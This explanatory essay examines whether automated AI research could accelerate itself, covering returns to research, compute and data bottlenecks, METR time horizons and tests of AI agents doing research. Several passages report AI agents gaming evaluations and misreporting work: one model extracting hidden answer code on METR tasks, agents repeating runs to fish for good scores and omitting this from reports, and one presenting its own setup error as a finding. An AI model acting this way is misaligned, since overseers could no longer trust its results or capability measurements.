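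Eth and Davidson start from these estimates, giving most weight to computer vision. They then make two upward adjustments, each of which could as much as double the estimate. The first is for improvements made after a model's main training, such as better prompting, whose benefits multiply those of better training. The second is for new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure. Their resulting range is about 1 to 4.

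They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a company whose stock of chips is fixed, because past researchers had more compute each year and so could keep finding easy improvements that worked only at a new, larger scale. In a fully automated loop, each doubling of AI software would take twice as long as the last if returns were 0.5, and about 30 per cent less time if they were 2. The range therefore covers both a loop that soon dies out and one that accelerates sharply, and the adjustments behind it are judgements rather than measurements.

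Whether compute counts as a research input matters even more. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) consider a case in which experimental compute makes up about two thirds of research effort. AI researchers can then multiply only the remaining third, which cuts the effective returns to about a third of their value and puts them below 1. This question is hard to settle with past data because staff and chips grew together. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

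### How fast are algorithms improving?

Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers usually calculate it as the improvement left after accounting for compute, much as economists calculate productivity. Suppose a new model is as capable as an older one would have been with 30 times as much training compute, but its developer used only 10 times as much. Researchers would attribute the remaining factor of 3 to better algorithms. Any error about compute changes this result directly, so if the developer had used only 5 times as much, the algorithmic improvement would be sixfold. Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of training compute for models since 2024 are uncertain, which makes recent progress especially hard to measure.

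The collected estimates of progress range from about 3 to 10 times a year. The threefold figure, from 2024, covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Two later estimates, which also cover the training after that stage, are 3.5 and 10 times a year. Over three years, threefold annual progress compounds to a factor of 27, and tenfold progress to a factor of 1,000.

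Part of the gap comes from what each estimate includes. Improvements made after pretraining can be large, and Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single one often helped as much in particular areas as a more than fivefold increase in training compute. Statistical uncertainty is also substantial. An Epoch AI study they cite estimates that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval alone corresponds to efficiency multiplying by between 1.8 and 5.3 each year.

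The answer also varies with the task. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image recognition system to the same level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. Its rougher estimate for the game of Go was a doubling every 4 months. Eth and Davidson put most weight on language models, which are the most likely basis for automated AI researchers.

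A single rate of algorithmic progress may be misleading even for one kind of model. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that pretraining algorithms improved by about 1.5 times a year for small models but 2.5 times for the largest. Some methods evidently help only with a great deal of compute. In an extreme case, AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips could invent excellent methods without producing a better model, because the methods would be useless until the developer bought more chips.

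A less discouraging explanation may be that companies knew their compute was growing, so their researchers had good reason to look for methods that suited large models. If compute stopped growing, they might look for different methods and find them. We can't tell from the historical record how well that search would go, because the leading companies have never had to try it.

### Putting numbers into the condition

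Cunningham and colleagues used estimates like these to calculate roughly whether AI progress is accelerating by itself. They multiplied three quantities, and the loop accelerates if the product is above 1.

1. **Returns to research: about 1.** They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, using the 2024 pretraining estimate. They assume that research effort triples too, since leading companies' staff grew two to three times a year and the world's AI chips about 3.3 times. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.
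2. **The effect of efficiency on ability: about 6.5.** This uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of AI ability that Epoch AI built from many benchmark scores. Comparing models trained with different amounts of compute gives the slope. A 1 per cent rise in compute adds about 0.065 points, and a tripling adds about 7. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency has the same effect, because doubling it is like doubling the compute.
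3. **The effect of ability on research effort: unknown.** They solve for the value that would bring the product to 1, which is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

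To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues looked back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. Studies at the time had not shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and engineers at Anthropic have since reported getting four times as much work done with AI as without it. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold increase is about 9 per cent per point. The three quantities then multiply to 0.56, a little over half of what acceleration requires.

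That is a useful benchmark, but at least four of the inputs are partly guesses. The table varies these one at a time, holding the rest fixed.

| Change to the inputs | Gain needed per ECI point | Actual gain per point | Product (threshold = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.2 |
| Returns are a third as high | 46% | 9% | 0.19 |
| Uplift is twofold | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
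| Uplift affects only a third of research inputs | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
| All the uplift came in the last 8 points | 15% | 19% | 1.1 |

Replacing the threefold estimate of algorithmic progress with the tenfold one is enough to put the loop over the threshold. But the swap may be unfair, because the tenfold estimate is more recent and research effort may also have grown faster by then. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this compute out because they didn't know how much companies spend on it. If it has become a large part of research effort, returns are lower than they assumed.

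The estimates of returns also come from dividing one growth rate by another, the method that overstated chess returns threefold. A similar overestimate here would mean the loop is far below the threshold. The error could equally be smaller or in the opposite direction, since the method gave results close to the more careful ones for computer vision and reinforcement learning.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the fourfold uplift is probably too high. It also measures engineers' work, which is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If AI multiplies only that third and experiments stay as slow as before, a fourfold uplift raises total research effort by only about 60 per cent. Anthropic published the survey with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the 16 points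 may also be the wrong distance to spread the uplift over.

The last row concerns timing. An average over 16 points counts early models that barely helped the same as later ones that helped a great deal. If the whole fourfold gain came in the second half of the period, each recent point was worth about 19 per cent more research effort, and the loop had already crossed the threshold. The gain was probably less concentrated than that, but Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each point to be rising. If the fourfold figure is right, their 9 per cent is therefore more likely to understate the effect of the latest points than to overstate it.

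Several of these errors could occur together and cancel out. Tenfold progress in algorithms combined with a twofold uplift gives a product of 0.59, almost the same as the original 0.56. The calibration could therefore be right about the loop today but badly wrong about two of its inputs, which would make it a poor guide to when the loop might cross the threshold.

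## Would shortages of compute, data or human judgement stop the loop?

A company with any number of automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, data to train the next model and, for now, people to do the work that AI does badly. Any of these could become a bottleneck if it stayed scarce while the number of automated researchers soared. Past returns to research can't rule this out, because staff, chips and data all grew at the same time.

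### A million researchers sharing the same chips

Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips for each of them to run one experiment a week. It then adds AI systems until it has a million researchers, but it gets no more chips for experiments. Every group of 1,000 researchers now has one experiment a week to share.

If thinking can't replace experiments at all, a company that adds researchers but no chips learns no faster than before. Economists call inputs perfect complements when, as with left and right shoes, more of one is useless without more of the other. But researchers may be able to substitute for chips by arguing over their ideas, discarding the bad ones and designing a single experiment that teaches as much as hundreds of careless ones.

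The elasticity of substitution measures where a real case lies between these extremes. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and adding researchers alone can speed up research only up to a limit. If it is 1 or more, there is no limit. The table shows how many times faster research would go on the same chips, using a standard economic formula that gives researchers and chips equal weight.

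| Elasticity of substitution | Twice as many researchers | A thousand times as many | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 330 | No ceiling |

Tom Davidson uses the same formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates for labour and machinery in the wider economy imply maximum speed-ups of between 2 and about 100 times. One estimate for US manufacturing is close to the 0.71 in the table. If that estimate held for AI research, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make it only about six times as fast.

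Davidson doubts that figures from factories apply to a self-improvement loop. In the factory data, the ratio of labour to machinery typically varies only about twofold, whereas the loop could multiply research labour by thousands. In the table, the predicted gain from doubling the number of researchers is almost the same for an elasticity of 0.71 (38 per cent) as for an elasticity of 1 (41 per cent). With a thousand times as many researchers, the predictions differ by a factor of more than six.

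### What AI companies' budgets show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself from how companies divided their spending between researchers and compute as prices changed. The elasticity is the percentage by which a company increases its compute per researcher when pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute.

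The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering various periods between 2014 and 2024. The simpler of two analyses assumes that researchers need raw compute. The other assumes that they need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, so each experiment takes more compute as those models grow.

The raw-compute version gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means chips and researchers can easily replace each other. The large-experiment version gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. With a thousand times as many researchers, research would go 330 times as fast under the first estimate and no faster under the second (the top and bottom rows of the table).

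The same budgets can support both answers because the two versions use different prices for what the companies bought. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as buyers do when they switch to a cheaper substitute. Large experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies still spent a growing share on them, as buyers do with something they can't replace.

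Neither version is clearly right. The raw-compute version has better data behind it. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the answer, and doing so changed the answer completely.

The large-experiment version has a serious weakness of its own, because its result depends entirely on how headcounts moved. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This means that when the calculation holds training compute constant, research compute can't vary either. The ratio is also in doubt, because the estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute went on experiments that year implies nine times as much as final training, not a third. A wrong ratio would do no harm if it stayed constant, but a change over the decade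 could distort both results.

If the elasticity is above 1, the loop's acceleration depends only on whether returns to research are high enough. If it is below 1, Whitfill and Wu show that the loop can keep accelerating indefinitely only if AI progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, a condition they find fairly implausible.

Ho and Whitfill think experiments are the best way to settle the question. They proposed giving teams randomly assigned compute budgets, testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much software progress comes from better data. They admitted that a test at the largest scale needs as much compute as training the largest models, which few organisations can afford.

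Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions of the test with random budgets. Companies could run the test with AI systems in place of human researchers, or ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Going by the table, a question about doubling would reveal only a very severe shortage of chips. An experiment with AI labour looks more promising, because a company could multiply that labour a thousandfold. Data on how companies divide their compute would also help, and Anthropic published a first snapshot in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

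### Getting by with fewer experiments

In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson assumed an elasticity of 1, which means that a shortage of chips slows progress but puts no ceiling on it. Davidson later thought this slightly too optimistic and put the most likely range between 0.83 and 1. He expects AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of experiments:

- They could run smaller experiments and extrapolate the results to larger models.
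- They could design experiments better, and stop unpromising ones early.
- They could make the software that runs the experiments more efficient.
- They could improve the tools and instructions around a finished model, which takes no large training run.

Only one such route has to work well, so he thinks it is misleading to picture AI research as a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. He adds that economic estimates describe the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if all their colleagues were as good as the best one instead of the typical one. Their median guess was a factor of six.

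Davidson argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Davidson also notes that the number of experiments near the size of the largest models has fallen sharply over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If only experiments of that size were informative, as a sceptic might argue, algorithmic progress should have slowed down.

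That is good evidence against an elasticity near zero but weaker evidence against one of 0.7, because companies hired many more researchers over the same decade, who could have made up for some of the missing experiments. Davidson bases his range largely on his view, formed partly in conversations with AI researchers, that a ceiling below 10 is implausible. Even he gave only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, within a year, better software alone could achieve what would otherwise take 100,000 times as much training compute.

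A fast takeoff can also still happen if there is a ceiling. With an elasticity of 0.83, a thousandfold increase in researchers makes research ten times as fast. The company would then make somewhat less than a decade's progress in its first year, because ideas get harder to find.

Training time is a separate limit. A model that takes three months to train can't help with research until it is ready, and adding researchers doesn't shorten the wait. Some discoveries also have to come one after another, and Ho and Whitfill remark that even an infinite number of researchers like Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes.

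But better algorithms shorten training. If efficiency rises tenfold, a company can train a model as good as its last one in 9 days instead of 90. It could also train for 30 days and get a model as good as the old algorithms would produce with over three times the compute. Shorter runs achieve less per round but allow more rounds. Training time therefore limits how fast the loop can run, but doesn't by itself make it die out.

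### Algorithms that need more compute

A fixed stock of chips could stop the loop even if AI researchers found new methods, because some methods help only when training compute increases. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines how common such methods have been. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the paper tries to identify which inventions were responsible.

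They first took a small modern language model, removed recent inventions from it one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the inventions had each saved less than half the compute. Their benefits also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from a new network design, gave a 22-fold improvement, but the measured total was 8-fold.

They then compared designs at several sizes. Nearly all language models now use the transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and replaced the older LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding one. They extrapolated this growing advantage to a typical compute budget for notable models in 2023 and estimated that the LSTM would need about 350 times as much compute as the transformer.

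A better balance between model size and training data added a further factor of 3.7, and also mattered more at large scale. Measured in doublings, these two changes together made up 88 per cent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. Everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6 over eleven years, or roughly 9 per cent a year.

The efficiency of a series of ever-larger modern models rises by about 63 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. A large part of what looked like steady algorithmic progress may therefore have come from one old invention, the transformer, which grew more valuable as companies bought more chips.

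Cunningham and colleagues wrote down an extreme version of this problem. If A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute, both in suitable units, then

> AI ability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Suppose T is 10. As A rises from 2 to 10, ability rises from 20 to 100. After that, better algorithms add nothing, and ability is still 100 when A reaches 50. But if the company then doubles its training compute to 20, ability jumps to 400, because the new chips make some of the stored-up ideas usable at once.

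Real algorithms are less extreme, and researchers may have favoured methods that suit large models only because they expected more compute. University laboratories, which have much less compute, already look for methods that work well in small training runs. A leading company also already has a lot of compute. If its AI researchers invented something as good as the transformer, the company would get the full benefit available at its present scale and miss only the extra benefit that comes with further growth.

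A shortage of compute can also make researchers miss good ideas. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an algorithm might look unimpressive or even harmful in small tests but still be valuable in a large model. That is a problem for Davidson's hope of learning from small experiments.

Their own study is more encouraging on this point than their warning. The largest model they trained had only 29 million parameters, yet they could see the transformer's lead widening. When they extrapolated that lead to the compute available in 2017, they got a factor of 77, reasonably close to an earlier estimate of 60. But they already knew which design had won, whereas a company looking for the next transformer would have to pick it out from many candidates.

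### Does progress come from data?

The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". According to Cunningham and colleagues, his argument covers both better filtering of pretraining text and the large sums companies spend on material for later training. If he is right, AI researchers who only invent better network designs are working on the less important part of the problem.

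The evidence on pretraining up to 2023 gives him limited support. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which the best new dataset made training ten times as efficient, but most of the older datasets were within a factor of three of one another. That is a useful gain, but small compared with the gain from the transformer. Their own experiments didn't test data. The balance may also have changed since 2023, as companies put more effort into the later stages of training.

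It seems that a company can gain from filtering only once. But much of the material for later training consists of tasks and ways to check the answers, and AI systems could help produce both. A program can check whether code runs or a proof is valid, so in those areas AI systems could make their own training material without waiting for people to write it.

It is much harder to do this for judgements that take years to prove right or wrong, such as whether a research programme was worth starting. A data shortage would therefore probably affect some abilities far more than others. This could produce the narrow progress that Cunningham and colleagues describe, mostly in optimising algorithms. They add that such progress might help relieve the shortage, for example by producing algorithms that learn from far fewer examples.

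One of Ho and Whitfill's proposed experiments would test how much of AI progress comes from data. Researchers could train old algorithms on new data and new algorithms on old data, and see which improved more. If data accounted for most of the progress, Ho and Whitfill would think a software-driven explosion less likely.

### When the easy gains run out

Shortages like these may cut an acceleration short rather than prevent it. In the earlier example of a training process with two steps that initially use equal resources, a 1 per cent improvement in one step at first raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. Once that step is ten times as efficient, another 1 per cent improvement adds only 0.09 per cent, and once it is a thousand times as efficient, 0.001 per cent. Even if AI keeps improving the step just as fast, training the next model becomes hardly any more efficient.

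METR saw something like a spurt of progress when it set AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people compete publicly. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 per cent. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence of where a company's progress would level off. They are consistent with the idea that AI quickly finds the improvements it is capable of finding, and that further progress then depends on a more capable model.

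### Work that only people can do

Tadepalli tried to estimate from data how soon that reach will extend, as part of testing whether his two conditions for acceleration hold. One condition concerns the work AI can do on the same chips, and the other concerns the limit set by tasks that only people can do.

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks, so he estimated the human share from METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Using the range of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculated that each doubling lets AI do 60 per cent of the work still left to people. Three doublings would leave people with about 6 per cent of the work they had at the start.

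Growth in training compute caused over half of that trend, and a loop running on fixed chips would not have that growth. Even so, Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling of research raises the human limit about 11-fold, far more than acceleration needs. The work that AI can do on the same chips rises only 2.1-fold, which is barely enough.

Because all these inputs are uncertain, he ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges:

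| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only the human limit rises fast enough | 37% |
| Only the work AI can do on the same chips rises fast enough | 7% |
| Neither rises fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure depends on the ranges he chose, especially for how quickly AI is becoming cheaper to run at a given level of performance. Progress never accelerated in the fifth of simulations where this cost fell most slowly, but it did in 85 per cent of the fifth where the cost fell fastest.

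His method may also underestimate how hard it is to automate human judgement. An expert might need only ten minutes to choose the right experiment, so a test based on task length would count this as easy even if AI did it badly. The model could err in the opposite direction too, because it treats AI with better judgement than any person merely as cheaper labour and so leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

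The model's most important omission is compute for experiments. If such compute makes up two thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assume, Tadepalli's returns for AI labour would fall from 1.07 to roughly a third of the threshold. His 49 per cent is therefore best read as assuming that AI researchers have found a way around the shortage of experiments.

### Less training compute than outsiders thought

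In December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in AI ability in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were ahead of all others, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. Outside estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

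If a model used less compute than researchers believed, better algorithms must explain more of its ability. Kaplan's figures therefore support the higher estimates of algorithmic progress, such as tenfold a year, over the threefold estimate that put the loop well below the threshold.

They also count, though less decisively, against the idea that AI ability stalls unless training compute keeps growing. Kaplan gave an upper limit for most models, not a year-by-year trend, and a commenter on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more compute than that limit.

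The figures also don't show that a company could manage with a fixed stock of chips. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true if companies need most of their chips to discover better algorithms and relatively few to train a model with them. In that case, a shortage of chips for experiments is the shortage most likely to hold back a million AI researchers. Tadepalli left this input out, and Whitfill and Wu could only guess at it.

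## How well can AI systems do AI research themselves?

AI systems can now do many well-defined research tasks faster than skilled people, but they do badly at running a whole project. Most of the evidence comes from tests of AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the results over many steps. Agents do best when the goal is clear and a computer can score each attempt quickly.

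### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model about six times on every task and fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model's chance of success is 50 per cent.

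The time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an agent works on them, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also doesn't show how much results vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

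| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | About 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11, 71 or over 270 hours |

METR (2026) gives three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon is 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, more than 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours if those attempts are left out (with a 95 per cent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours). METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate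 AI research.

Even without the cheating, the test had been running out of hard tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged it to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took a person eight hours or more, and METR now warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable. The rise from minutes to hours is well established, but the table can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed since the spring.

Unlike much real work, the tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they need no knowledge of a particular company's code. METR therefore compares an agent to a new hire or a freelancer. According to METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a popular coding benchmark.

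### Making code run faster

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same exercise, which is to take code that trains a small AI model and make it run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The comparison with earlier models and with people is impressive, but the figure of 52 means little by itself. Anthropic notes that it depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that nobody should expect a similar speed-up in real training.

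Agents have much more trouble with code that experts have already optimized. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which models had to speed up the training of a small image-recognition network. The fastest known program took 1.98 seconds. Neither Claude Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.5 could improve it, so the testers had to give them an older program that took 2.59 seconds as a starting point.

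The contributions of people and AI can be compared in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to the level of GPT-2 in the shortest time. Its 77 successive records have cut that time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, found that AI systems had helped set four recent records. One made training about 1.2 per cent faster by replacing slow loops with standard library calls, and another gained about 0.9 per cent by combining two operations on the chip. By contrast, Muon, a human entrant's new method for adjusting a network's numbers, cut the time by 21 per cent, and developers have since used it to train models with a trillion parameters.

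That comparison is a little unfair to AI, because Muon dates from 2024, when training still took about half an hour and there was more room for improvement. AI can also find improvements that experts have missed. The researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on his own training code for two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training about 11 per cent faster. Karpathy said the improvements were real but not yet groundbreaking research. Google's AlphaEvolve system made an important piece of the code used to train Gemini models 23 per cent faster.

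Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran 153 attempts at a version of the speedrun with 18 models, and some attempts lasted eight days. The company was not strongly convinced that methods developed in such a contest would work for training large models. The same doubt applies to all these exercises, including those in which people still outperform AI.

### Low apples and high apples

Cunningham and Shetty explain this pattern by comparing an algorithm to an apple tree. Each apple is a possible improvement. An AI agent is a cheap, fast robot that can reach only the lower branches, while a person is slow but can reach the whole tree. The share of apples left on the tree is

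> apples left = λ × e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)

Here λ (lambda) is the share of apples within the robot's reach, and *h* and *a* are the amounts of searching that people and agents have done. The first term covers the low apples, which people and agents are both picking, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick. Each unit of search finds the same fraction of the remaining apples within reach.

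Suppose that agents can reach half the apples, and that a given amount of money buys ten times as much searching from agents as from people. The table shows the share of apples picked when a company spends all its money on agents or all of it on people.

| Money spent | Agents only | People only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 10% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 5 | 50% | 39% |
| 10 | 50% | 63% |
| 20 | 50% | 86% |

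In this model, a company with 10 units to spend should spend the first 2.2 on agents and the rest on people, which yields 75 per cent of the possible improvements. Spending more on agents would add almost nothing, because they soon run out of improvements they can find. Agents can therefore look superhuman on fresh code and useless on code that experts or other agents have already improved. Cunningham and Shetty estimated, very roughly, that agents in March 2026 could improve a leading algorithm by as much as a professional would in a week to a month. Running the agent a second time would not produce the same gain again.

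In most models of the self-improvement loop, better AI either multiplies what researchers get done or adds more researchers, and research stays faster from then on. In the apple-picking model, each new AI system brings a burst of progress, after which research returns to the pace that people can manage until a more capable system arrives.

Bursts of AI progress can still become self-sustaining if enough discoveries are just beyond the ability of current AI systems. Suppose we rank possible discoveries on a difficulty scale from 0 to 100, and a new model can reach 10 points higher than the last one. Suppose also that each 1 per cent of all discoveries it makes in those 10 points lets the next model reach 1.5 points higher. If 8 per cent of discoveries lie there, the next gain is 12 points, and progress speeds up with each model. If only 5 per cent do, the next gain is 7.5 points, and progress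 fades. Nobody knows how the discoveries are distributed by difficulty.

The model fits the nanoGPT experiment, in which METR's agents found improvements cheaply and then stalled after spending a few thousand dollars. But it leaves out that AI can also contribute by speeding up human researchers, and that a human discovery can create new improvements that are easy for AI to find. Cunningham and Shetty expect these effects, along with frequent releases of new models, to make overall progress look smooth even if each AI model quickly runs out of improvements to find.

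### Choosing what to try

In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether agents could devise their own experiments. It gave them an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured the gap between how well the weak supervisor does by itself and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of compute.

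This is the best result so far for AI as a researcher, because the agents designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents spent a total of 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a week. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses. The agents had a score to aim for and hundreds of hours to try things, so they may have found methods that suited the test setting more than the underlying problem.

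Anthropic also tested judgement more directly. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the work, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model's idea was judged better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

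Anthropic had picked these moments because the person chose badly, so the best model of late 2025, which won 51 per cent of the time, did about as well as a known mistake. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. A model that won 64 per cent of the first kind and 20 per cent of the second would win 42 per cent of an even mixture, and good researchers presumably choose well more than half the time. The improvement over five months is evidence that the models' judgement is getting better, but letting them decide would still have made most researchers' decisions worse. They could be more useful as a second opinion, if the researcher can tell when to follow their advice.

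### Running a whole project

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an Epoch AI test of the full process of inventing a method. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked for a new technique for the later stages of training a model. The standard to match was a recent paper, which neither model had seen, in which human researchers got a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

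Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's achieved 35 per cent of the paper's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent after adjusting for the slowdown, and even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. A company using such agents would need people to check every claim, which would take up some of the time the agents save.

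Newer models had probably seen the paper during training, so Epoch could test whether coming up with the idea was the only difficulty. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method from memory, but it still fell short. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Agents evidently have trouble both coming up with a difficult research idea and carrying one out.

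The test makes AI look worse than human researchers partly because it used a successful paper, and researchers publish successes far more often than failures. Nobody asked a group of human researchers to invent something equally good in the same 3,000 hours, and many might have failed if asked. The test also covers only one paper, so the 15 per cent figure could be quite different for another.

A second test avoided part of this problem by requiring publishable work instead of a particular gain. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of compute. The papers' original authors scored the agents' work 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. They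 misjudged what would be good enough to publish, handled dead ends badly, and lost track of their instructions.

Epoch also tested AI on its own staff's work, which is research about AI rather than the invention of new algorithms. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees, and a score of 100 per cent meant that it could hand the task over to AI. In October, the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

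Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean AI is 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, since the remaining parts may be the hardest. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who read the report without checking the set-up would be misled about those abilities.

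Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A model can therefore lead the index and still fall short of the standard Epoch sets for its staff. This is a reason for caution about calculations that use the index to predict how much AI helps research, such as Cunningham and colleagues' calibration of the loop.

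### A program that rewrites its own code

In most of these tests, the agent improves something other than itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which the Japanese company Sakana AI and researchers at the University of British Columbia presented in 2025, works on its own code. It consists of a language model and a surrounding program, called a harness, that contains the model's instructions, its tools for reading and editing files, and the steps it follows on a task. The system repeats this cycle:

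1. It picks an agent from an archive, which at first contains only one.
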